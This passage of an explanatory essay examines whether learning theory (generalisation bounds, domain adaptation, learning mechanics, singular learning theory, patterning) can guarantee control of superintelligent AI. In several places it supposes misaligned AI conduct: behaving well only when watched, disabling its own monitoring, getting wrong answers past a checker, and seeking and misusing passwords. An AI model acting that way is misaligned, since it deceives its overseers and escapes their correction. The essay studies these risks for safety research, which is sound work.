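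Such methods work when new cases resemble old ones in the ways that matter, and people need at least a rough theory to know which ways those are. For aspirin, they could draw on long experience of human bodies. A superintelligent AI would differ from its predecessors in how much it could do and how well people could check it, and these differences are the most likely to affect whether people can control it. The premise is plausible for superintelligent AI, even though it fails as a general rule. The theory could be partial. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulators of cars and drugs work with the best theory available, which is sometimes wrong.

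### Steam engines, aircraft and cryptography

A common objection is that useful machines often come before the theory that explains them. Simon and colleagues themselves note that steam engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, and that aeroplanes built by trial and error helped to motivate aerodynamics. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for over a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824.

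Early boilers sometimes exploded and killed the people nearby, but other engineers could examine the wreckage and build stronger ones. They also knew what pressure a boiler had to hold, so they could test it at a higher one, and a boiler that survived would probably be safe in use. Nobody knows how to design a similar test for an AI, in which it faces a harder version of its future situation and passing makes good behaviour in the real one more or less certain.

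Aviation began with trial and error too, but its standards rose as more people flew. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that control theory and related fields let engineers build aircraft and cars with an extremely low chance of failure, and that machine learning has no equivalent. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that computers in civil aircraft need formal mathematical checks, and that these are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Developers have mostly designed neural networks for performance rather than for such checks.

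However, airlines adopted flight software without waiting for anyone to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. Butler and Finelli warned that major disasters were almost certain unless methods of design and verification changed a great deal, but fatal airline accidents nevertheless became rarer. Careful design, backup systems and accident investigations seem to have achieved more safety than testing alone could demonstrate. This is good evidence that a technology can be safe even if nobody has measured or proved its safety in advance. But the industry could recover from its mistakes. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators grounded the model in 2019 and Boeing changed its software.

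Cryptography looks more like the problem of controlling a superintelligent AI, because it involves an opponent who searches for the weakest point. A cipher that works on a billion ordinary messages may still be easy to break. Cryptographers therefore define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, and often prove that any successful attack would also solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard. That belief is based partly on years of failed attempts to solve the problem, and a better algorithm could overturn it, so cryptography needs experience as well as proof. Replacing a broken cipher can protect future messages, but not those an attacker has already recorded.

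The comparison is weakest on specification. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody should get into a computer without valid credentials. They consider "don't drive humanity extinct" a much more complex requirement and suggest starting with the easier ones.

### The case for testing and fixing

Another objection is that mathematicians contributed little to making networks recognise objects, so it may seem unlikely that they could guarantee control of a superintelligence. In the 1980s, many researchers treated computer vision as a branch of applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probability and optimisation. Networks trained on large collections of images later did far better. Simon and colleagues agree that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning.

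One reply is that improving image recognition and controlling superintelligent AI call for different methods. Trial and error works very well for image recognition because a failed attempt does little harm and shows up immediately in the score. Neither is true of a rare and irreversible failure. This explains why a theory would be valuable for control, but it gives no reason to expect that we will find one. Simon and colleagues also answer sceptics by noting that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. That is a fair defence of their field, but a theory that takes decades could come too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

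Supporters of testing can also point out that repeated correction has worked reasonably well so far. Developers have found and reduced many kinds of bad behaviour, and they learn from failures that no theorist predicted. Repeated correction also works well at first on the program in Butler and Finelli's example.

But repeated correction can weaken a safety test. Suppose a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers try and fail to repair it 20 times, testing each version independently, the chance that at least one faulty version passes is 64%. Stanovsky and colleagues raise the same concern about benchmarks, which lose their value when developers keep revising models until they pass. Fresh tests reduce the problem, as long as developers don't revise the model in response to those too.

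Timing gives a stronger reason to favour practical methods. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A partial safeguard available today would prevent 60% of catastrophes, leaving a risk of 4%. A safeguard based on proof would prevent 99%, but has only a 30% chance of being ready in time. Relying on the proof would leave an overall risk of about 7%:

0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 10% ≈ 7%

To match the partial safeguard, the proof would need a 61% chance of being ready in time. So developers who will deploy anyway should install the partial safeguard first.

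The calculation changes if developers are willing to wait for the proof, which would then reduce the risk to 0.1%. It also changes if they face the risk repeatedly, because a 4% risk in each of ten generations of AI gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one catastrophe. Researching both safeguards makes sense unless they compete for the same people and money, in which case the choice depends heavily on how soon a proof could arrive.

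Stacking several partial safeguards is worthwhile, but multiplying their failure rates together is justified only with evidence that they fail independently. If they do, three safeguards that each miss one failure in 1,000 would together miss only one in a billion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption on 27 versions of one program, using a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. AI monitors might share weaknesses in the same way, especially if developers trained them on similar data.

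### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful?

The claim that AI safety needs theory may mean several things, and the easiest to defend is that theory is useful. *Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* compares theory with fluid mechanics, which engineers use to design aircraft and cars. It adds that theory may be necessary in applications that require a high level of control and predictability, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

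A theory, or even a proof, would not be enough. The proof may cover the wrong property, or the real machine may not match the mathematical description. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example of such a mismatch in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A circuit diagram might imply that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But in an attack called rowhammer, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the protected cell. A proof about the diagram can be correct even though real transistors don't behave exactly as the diagram shows.

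Whether theory is necessary depends on whether the goal is safety or extremely high confidence in it. Tegmark and Omohundro call proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks). If a guarantee means a proof, this is true almost by definition, but it doesn't follow that an unproved system would be unsafe. They argue that without a proof, malicious AIs would very likely find and exploit vulnerabilities, but this assumes that there are vulnerabilities to find. They also distinguish a world that "turns out to be safe" from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is. Their argument that proof is necessary is much stronger for that confidence than for safety itself.

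Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers on AI, don't ask for proof. They doubt that anyone could prove, even in principle, that an AI will behave well in the real world, and they accept that society should take justified risks. They object that developers understand so little about the AIs they are growing that disaster is the expected result. On this view, the missing theory matters because it might reduce an extreme danger to an ordinary engineering risk, even if some chance of failure always remained.

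## What do generalisation bounds promise about large networks?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, as long as both come from the same source. Such bounds are learning theory's oldest way of dealing with untried cases. The test with 299 road signs also dealt with untried cases, but it needed fresh images that had played no part in training. When developers choose a model and score it on the same data, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan call a "double dip" in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the score tends to be better than the model's performance on new data. A generalisation bound limits that gap.

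### Deriving the simplest bound

Start with one model that the developers fixed before they saw any data. Each example gives it a loss between 0 and 1 (for a classifier, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, covers the model's average loss on n independent examples. The chance that the true loss exceeds this measured loss by more than ε is at most:

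e^(−2nε²)

Training, however, picks a model after seeing the data, and it may pick one that was merely lucky. Suppose it picks from a finite set H of |H| models. The chance that at least one of them was lucky by more than ε is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

|H| e^(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ, the accepted risk of being wrong, and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies:

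true loss ≤ training loss + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Since the inequality holds for all the models at once, it holds for whichever one training picks, and the method of picking doesn't matter.

Because of the logarithm, the margin grows slowly with the number of models to choose from. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is 1.2 percentage points for a single model fixed in advance and 2.2 points for the best of 1,000 models.

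Neural networks have far more possible settings. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion), whose natural logarithm is about 11 billion. With a million training examples, the margin is about 75. The loss can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. With 10¹² independent examples, the margin falls to about 0.07. So a large network can have a useful bound, but only with far more independent examples than parameters.

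### Networks that can memorise

Image classifiers worked well with far fewer examples than that. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed why the simple bound could not explain this. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters still learned all the training labels, but it classified only 9.8% of test images correctly, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the same network also learned all the training labels, and it classified 86% of test images correctly.

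H, n and the training loss are the same in both cases. A bound that depends only on these has to allow for the 90% error rate of the network trained on random labels, so it can't guarantee the 14% error rate of the other network. Classical theory's more refined measures of the size of H have the same weakness. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the models in H can fit random labels, and these networks fit them almost perfectly.

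A useful bound therefore has to depend on which model training found. The sum above gave each model an equal share of the accepted risk δ, but a theorist can instead give each model h a share δP(h), where P is a set of probabilities (a "prior") chosen before seeing the data. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)). If P assigns higher probabilities to models with shorter descriptions, this term is only about C × ln 2 for a network that compresses to C bits. With a million examples, a billion-parameter network that compressed to 100,000 bits would have a margin of about 0.19 instead of 75. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed this much, because its weights have to contain all the information in the labels.

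PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea from one model to a probability distribution over similar models. The bounds are weaker when this distribution is further from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied such a bound to small networks that they trained on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. After training, they used further optimisation to find how much random noise each weight could tolerate without causing many more errors. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise can be described with few digits. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 parameters.

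The bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 16.1% for this network, and the bounds for all six networks they trained on true labels were between 16% and 22%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was 135%, which is vacuous, as it should have been.

These numbers are still poor compared with an ordinary test. Held-out images gave an upper limit of about 3%, so a developer who only wants assurance about new digits should use a test set. The guarantee also covers the noisy version of the network, which draws its weights afresh for each image, and not the original. The result mattered as an explanation. It showed that training had found a broad region of good solutions, and that this was enough to prove some generalisation. (Singular learning theory also studies the geometry of such regions.)

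Most other bounds at the time depended on the size of the weights, or on how far training had moved them. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these bounds got worse with more data. In one set of experiments, ten times as many training examples cut the test error by almost two thirds, while the bounds grew nearly fivefold. This problem was less severe when training averaged over more examples at each step.

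Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, which requires training loss to be close to true loss for every model in a set H at once. They constructed tasks in which gradient descent learns a classifier with a tiny true error, at most ε. For almost any training set in these tasks, there is another, equally typical one on which the learned classifier gets every example wrong. Its true loss is at most ε but its loss on that other set is 1, so a uniform bound can't be smaller than 1 − ε, even when H includes only classifiers that gradient descent would produce. PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in these examples. The proof leaves open whether such bounds could work when developers add an explicit penalty for large weights.

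### Text does not come as independent examples

The derivation of the simple bound requires independent examples, but each token in a language model's training data depends on the ones before it. "York" is much more likely after "New", and a document that mentions whales once will probably mention them again. The bound therefore can't treat each token as a separate example, even though models train on trillions of tokens, which looks like enough data for even this bound.

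One solution is to count each document as a single example. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, which gave the first useful bounds for large language models. They also had to cap the usual loss for next-token prediction, which has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. They did this by mixing a small amount of random guessing into the model's predictions.

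There are far fewer documents than tokens, so Lotfi and colleagues had to compress their models severely. They proved that a compressed GPT-2 with 124 million parameters would predict the wrong next token at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. A normally trained GPT-2 predicted much better, with a loss of 4.35 bits per token on held-out text, but the bound on its loss was 70.76 bits. That bound was vacuous because random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits.

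The other solution is to use a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. For each token, the expected loss given the text so far is subtracted from the model's actual loss. This difference averages zero whatever text came before, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. If the stakes are limited, the gambler's average winnings per round will almost certainly be close to zero after many rounds, even if each stake is based on earlier results. Azuma's inequality then replaces Hoeffding's, and every token counts as an example.

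In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) applied this to versions of Meta's Llama 2 models stored at about two bits per parameter, using 1.2 trillion tokens. The error rate was guaranteed to be at most 47.5% for the model with 7 billion parameters and at most 58.3% for the one with 70 billion. The second bound is higher because a larger model takes more bits to describe. By the simple formula, the description adds about 6 percentage points to the bound for the smaller model and about 20 for the larger one.

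People really used these models, but Lotfi and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only new next tokens after contexts already in the dataset, not different contexts. They argue that it is still informative, since many continuations are possible after most contexts, and a model could not predict them all by memorising one. Among GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound was also closely correlated with performance on other tasks. For control, though, the main concern is how an AI behaves in new contexts.

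### Do the bounds improve as models grow?

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. A model is compute-optimal if its developers divided a fixed computing budget between model size and training data in the way that gives the best performance. The best split is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and this ratio stays the same as models grow.

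Their bound adds four terms to the training loss. All depend, directly or indirectly, on the complexity C, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the model, times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. In a typical case with three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is about 1/9, and the terms are as follows (in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits):

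| Term | What it pays for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| C × ln(vocabulary size) | the model's complexity | 1.22 |
| √(2C) | capping the loss | 0.47 |
| loss from rounding the weights | compression | 0.10 |
| √C × variation in the loss | unevenness between tokens | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats per token. If the training loss is 2 nats, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. This means that in training the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. The theorem guarantees at least about 2%, and guessing would give 0.002%.

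Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, and found that it got tighter as the models got larger, because the loss varied less and rounding hurt the larger models less. The biggest term stayed the same at a fixed number of bits per parameter. However, their estimates suggest that the information a model absorbs grows only with about the square root of its size, in which case this term would eventually shrink too. So these theorems give no reason to expect average performance to generalise worse as models get larger. A superintelligent system might have a better bound of this kind than today's models.

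### Bounds in 2026

Researchers have since moved towards more compact descriptions of what a model has learned. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts about 10,000 active features in a model's internal activity instead of billions of parameters. With 200,000 calibration samples, this gives GPT-2 Small a bound of 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 bits for random guessing. With 32,000 samples, the bound is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

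Developers can also leave the network unchanged and search only for a good prompt. There are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 216. With 1,000 examples, the simple bound gives a margin of 0.33, however large the network is. With 100 examples the simple bound is vacuous, but *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gets useful bounds from small datasets by using more informative priors.

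The strongest recent result is by Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer, for example by running the model's code against tests. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million problems in each.

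Their method relies on the fact that a bound's penalty depends on the final model and not on the search that found it. They first trained a "teacher" with no tight limit on its size. They then trained a "student" to imitate it, allowing only a tiny, coarsely rounded change to the original weights. The reported penalties imply that this change fits into less than a kilobyte in at least three of the four subjects. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11 percentage points of the students' measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the original model's accuracy.

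This is a real advance on 96.41%, but it requires the original model to be fixed independently of the training problems. That is hard to check for public problems that may have been in the model's earlier training data. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown such extreme compression works for models hundreds of times larger.

### What a low average leaves out

Even if theorists overcame all these difficulties and proved a very tight bound, it would limit only the average error. If a system performs 10¹⁰ actions and one in a million is harmful, it will take about 10,000 harmful actions, any of which might be irreversible.

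Current bounds are very far from guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million. The bound is tightest when a model makes no errors in training, because the formula then divides the model's complexity by the number of training examples without taking a square root. Even then, guaranteeing that rate for a model described by 5,000 bits would take about 3.5 billion independent examples.

The looseness matters more for safety than for explaining generalisation. If the loss is capped as Finzi and colleagues suggest, the worst possible prediction has a loss of about 13 nats. A model could therefore meet the guarantee of 3.8 nats per token while predicting normally on five tokens out of six and as badly as possible on the sixth.

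The usual loss for a language model also measures only how well it predicts text, and harmful text can be as predictable as any other. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant. The bound by Zhu and colleagues is closer to this because it covers correct answers, but "correct" means whatever the checking program accepts. If a model had learned to get wrong answers past the checker, the theorem would guarantee that it kept doing so at nearly the same rate.

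In principle, a theorist could choose a loss that equals 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise. The same derivation would work, but someone would have to label every training example correctly, including actions whose harm people can't recognise. An AI that behaved well in training because it expected to be caught if it didn't would have zero training loss and a very low bound on its expected loss.

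### When situations become more or less common

All the bounds so far assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in training and q(x) its probability in use. The failure rate in use is the sum of q(x) × loss(x) over all situations. This is the same as summing:

[q(x) / p(x)] × p(x) × loss(x)

If no situation is more than w times as common in use as in training, the ratio in brackets is at most w, so the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in training. With w = 10, a guarantee of at most one failure in a million in training becomes a guarantee of at most one in 100,000 in use.

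The road-sign classifier that failed on every night image reaches this limit. If it is used only at night, such images become 200 times as common, and its error rate rises from 0.5% to 200 × 0.5% = 100%.

For a situation that never occurs in training, p(x) is zero and w has no upper limit, so the bound allows any failure rate. Many of the situations that matter most for control are of this kind, such as an AI's first real opportunity to disable its own monitoring.

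*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a bound that avoids the ratio. The bound compares a source (the training situations) with a target (the situations in which the model is used). It applies to tasks with two possible answers, and its proof is short. Let h be the trained model, and let h* be the model in H with the lowest combined error on source and target, written λ.

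1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree.
2. Let D be the largest difference, for any pair of models in H, between how often they disagree on the target and on the source. Then h and h* disagree on the target at most D more often than on the source.
3. Wherever they disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

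If the source error is 1%, D is 5% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 8%. Unlike w, D can stay small even when some target situations never occur in the source, if the models in H rarely disagree about them.

Developers can estimate the source error before deployment. To estimate D, they need examples of target situations, but not the correct answers for them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains how to estimate D by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples and measuring how well it does. If even the best classifier in the relevant set can barely separate them, D is small.

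This works for simple models but fails for large networks. Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit any labels, so they could learn to label every example in two finite samples correctly as "source" or "target". The estimate of D would then be 1, its highest possible value, even if both samples came from the same distribution. The survey's formula also adds a correction for sampling error. This correction alone exceeds 100 for the smaller networks in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, using the best known limit on their complexity and a million examples in each sample.

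The term λ is the one developers cannot measure beforehand, even in principle, because it depends on the right answers in the target. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) calls it "unobserved". It is zero if a single model in H gives the right answer everywhere, and large if the right answers conflict. For example, Wing's dented car door matters on the inspection line but not on the road. An AI agent could face a similar conflict if deleting files was harmless in testing but destroyed someone's work in real use, and the agent could not tell the two apart.

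Developers who have new labelled examples from the target hardly need this theory, because they can test the finished model on them. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this case, and because it covers such a test, it has no term for the length of the model's description. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study what else a learner could assume when such labels are missing, and note that success depends on how similar the source and target are. It is uncertain whether they would be similar enough for a superintelligent system in situations that nobody has met.

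### Systems that change their own inputs

Many systems influence the data they later receive, although a classifier that labels photographs has little such influence. Grote and colleagues call this "performativity", and give the examples of epidemic models that affect lockdown policy and financial models that move markets. Using such a model changes the source of its data, so a bound that held when the model was released may stop applying as a result.

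The effect is stronger for an agent, because each action helps determine its next situation. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in familiar situations, and each mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar. It then has about a 10% chance of reaching an unfamiliar situation during a 100-step task, and a higher chance during a longer one. Once it does, a bound based on familiar situations no longer limits its errors.

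Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers some interaction, treating a whole conversation as one example. In their database tasks, the model could query the database for up to five turns before answering. The theorem also extends to environments that respond at random, as long as the randomness follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the model. It excludes online tools that change over time and environments that differ between training and use.

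An agent pursuing a goal might also seek out unusual situations. Suppose one training task in 100 million leaves an administrator's password within reach, and the model misuses it whenever it can. This adds almost nothing to the average loss. But if the model has learned to look for passwords, it may find one in 1% of tasks once deployed, a million times as often as in training. The ratio w then depends on the model's own behaviour, which the bound was supposed to constrain.

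## Can a science of training predict how a model will turn out?

A theory of training would predict a model, or at least some of its features, from the data and the training method, whereas a generalisation bound covers whichever model training produces. If those features mattered for control, developers could use the theory before a dangerous system existed.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that parts of such a theory already exist. They call it learning mechanics because it describes how a network moves through the space of possible parameter values, much as ordinary mechanics describes how objects move under forces.

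They give five kinds of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Others become easier to analyse when their width or depth goes to infinity. Simple formulas fit measurements such as the loss, even where nobody can derive the formulas. Theorists can also separate the effects of some training settings, such as the learning rate, from everything else. Finally, networks with different designs often end up alike. For example, different types of image generator can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

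Learning mechanics aims to predict averages over many weights or examples, and Simon and colleagues think this would help with safety. A technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly, and a theory could identify the quantities worth measuring. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. For example, researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and learning mechanics might show when this is true.

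### Strong patterns first

One solved case is the deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same result, but training is still complicated because the weights multiply one another.

Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for suitable data and starting weights, training splits into separate problems, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. In a two-layer network, two weights a and b handle each pattern, and their product u = ab should reach the pattern's strength, s. The loss is (s − ab)²/2. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both move slowly while both are small. If they start equal and the training steps are tiny, the product changes at the rate:

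du/dt = 2u(s − u)

So u grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off at s. Suppose one pattern has strength 4 and another has strength 1, and both products start at 0.001. The stronger pattern reaches half its final value at time 1.04, when the weaker one is still below 1% of its own. The weaker pattern gets halfway at time 3.45.

Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. This suggests that if a rule of good behaviour is a strong pattern in the training data and its exceptions are weak patterns, a model will learn the rule early and the exceptions late, or never if training stops too soon.

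### Scaling laws and learning rates

Within one family of networks, the test loss falls as a power of the computation, the data or the number of parameters. These relationships are called scaling laws. For computation C, the law has the form:

L ≈ c × C^(−α)

If α is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Developers can fit such a curve to small training runs and extrapolate it to a large one. Nobody can yet reliably calculate α in advance for realistic networks, though Simon and colleagues expect theorists to make major progress on this within a decade.

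A scaling law also predicts only the loss. *You Are What You Eat* compares AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. Chemical engineers know the product's properties in advance, but AI developers can't predict exactly what a model will be able to do.

The method for reusing a learning rate on a wider network, described earlier, is called μP (maximal update parameterization). It came from asking how to shrink the starting weights as a network's width goes to infinity. If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the hidden units barely change during training, so the network learns no new internal features. If they shrink in proportion to 1/width, the hidden units have to change. Theorists found that every workable way of scaling the settings leads to one of these two outcomes, and μP is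 the one that lets the network learn features.

Greg Yang and colleagues tested the method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned settings on a model with 13 million parameters and used them to train the 350-million-parameter BERT-large, which beat the published results for that model. The tuning took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. Settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model also allowed a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to beat its published results, and this tuning took 7% as much computation as the main training run. Researchers still use the method. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), for example, used a simplified version to set its learning rate.

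This is a success for theory, because the calculation determined which quantities to rescale and by how much. But the best learning rate is the one that gives the lowest average loss, and two models with the same average loss can behave very differently in situations missing from the data.

### Could the theory explain a language model's behaviour?

Sceptics object that theorists understand only very primitive networks. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to large language models will be hard and slow, but they point out that μP is useful even without a theory of the whole model. They also think the search for a theory has better prospects than in past decades, because researchers have many more successful systems to study and can test ideas on them quickly.

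Another objection is that equations about weights are too far removed from what a model does. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers can study networks at several levels, as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. In this analogy, learning mechanics is the physics, while a model's goals and personality belong to psychology, which they say is the level furthest from physics. They hope interpretability will connect the two, so their theory alone is unlikely to predict whether a model will try to deceive people.

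Some sceptics expect AI to understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think human experts will probably stay involved in the main discoveries. They also think people need a theory they can follow unless they are willing to let AIs police themselves. This second point doesn't depend on how fast AI improves at research.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Simon and colleagues see as another route to the same goal, deals more directly with which solution training will find. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades. It starts from the fact that many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. A network that computes abx, for example, gives the same outputs whenever the product ab is the same, so its best settings form a curve rather than the single point that classical statistics often assumes.

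The theory measures a solution's complexity by how precisely training has to set the parameters to keep the loss within a small amount ε of the minimum. If the loss rises as t² when the parameters move by t in some direction, t must be between −√ε and √ε, so its range shrinks as ε^(1/2). If the loss rises as t⁴, the range shrinks only as ε^(1/4). If the direction doesn't affect the loss, the range doesn't shrink at all. In simple cases, multiplying the ranges gives a volume that shrinks as ε^λ, where λ is the sum of the exponents. This λ is the local learning coefficient. It is d/2 for a model with d parameters that all matter separately, but only 1/2 for the network that computes abx, because only one direction changes its behaviour.

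In Bayesian inference, each setting has a probability that depends on how well it predicts the data. After n examples, a solution with average loss L gets a factor of e^(−nL). The settings around it that do about equally well (with a loss within 1/n of L) have a volume of about n^(−λ). Multiplying the two gives the probability of the whole region, and the negative logarithm of that is its free energy:

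F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe's full proof uses resolution of singularities, a deep theorem from algebraic geometry.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.01 and λ = 10, while an exact one has L = 0 and λ = 100. Their free energies are as follows:

| Examples | Simple solution | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 921 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 1,151 |
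| 110,000 | 1,216 | 1,161 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,138 | 1,382 |

The simple solution is favoured until n reaches about 104,000, when its extra loss, 0.01n, overtakes its advantage in complexity, 90 ln n. Ignoring smaller terms in the formula, the odds are more than 10¹⁵ to one in favour of the simple solution at 100,000 examples, and about 10²⁴ to one against it at 110,000. Steadily adding data could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.

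### Selecting the wrong solution

*You Are What You Eat* applies this argument to alignment. Suppose the exact solution is what the developers intended, and the simple one is a shortcut that usually gives the same answers. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model might need fewer effective parameters to learn the shortcut than to learn the values exactly. Bayesian inference could then favour the shortcut even if the training data specified the right behaviour perfectly. Compressing the finished model to run on a phone or robot could make this worse, since compression also sacrifices accuracy for simplicity.

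In the worked example, more data eventually solves the problem because the shortcut makes mistakes that increase its loss. If the shortcut makes no mistakes in training, the two solutions have equal loss. The odds in favour of the shortcut, which has the lower λ, are then about n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference in λ. If that difference is 1, the odds are 1,000 to one after 1,000 examples and a million to one after a million, so more data of the same kind makes the shortcut more likely. A model that behaved well in training only because it expected people to be watching would also have no extra loss.

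However, the formula doesn't show that misaligned solutions are simpler. A deceptive model has to detect when people are watching, which an honest model doesn't need to do, so the honest model might have the lower λ. To use the argument, researchers would need to measure λ for both kinds of model.

### Steering training with data

Researchers usually estimate λ by adding random noise to a network's weights while pulling them towards low loss and back towards their trained values. The estimate is the average rise in the loss, multiplied by a scale factor. In the simplest case, each tightly constrained direction in weight space adds 1/2 to the estimate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this method on transformers, the type of network behind language models.

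The same noisy copies can help researchers decide what data to train on. If the copies that do worse on training example A also tend to do worse on test B, then giving A more weight in training should improve performance on B. A susceptibility measures this effect. In a method called patterning, researchers calculate the susceptibility for every training example, choose the change they want in the model, and solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

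Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, first tried it on a language model with 3 million parameters. Such models develop "induction" circuits, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to this circuit, then trained four models at each of four weightings of those tokens. The circuit almost never formed when the tokens had no weight, and it formed earlier when they had two or four times the usual weight. Ordinary models usually had one induction head (a part of the circuit), while those with the highest weighting often had three.

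Their second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as "(())", but left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned.

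On the original data, most networks counted, and the average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%. Wang and Murfet then added strings that were nearly nested, which should raise λ for the nesting rule. All 100 networks trained on this dataset learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of brackets raised the average to 50%. Both rules gave the same answer on every added string, so the new data gave no direct evidence of which rule was right.

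This is good evidence that data can select between solutions that look identical in training. But the explanation was less successful than the prediction, because the nearly equal strings were meant to raise λ for counting and instead lowered it for both rules, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet also found the useful kinds of string by measuring 30 networks, some of which had learned counting and others nesting. To do the same for deception, researchers would need honest and deceptive models, and a reliable way to tell them apart.

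### A test on a larger model

Patterning had its first practical test in September 2026, on a reward model with 9 billion parameters (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). Reward models grade another model's answers while it trains, and they tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues, who work at Resolution, see correcting this bias as a basic test of control, because developers who can't correct such a simple bias have little reason to expect success with more serious ones.

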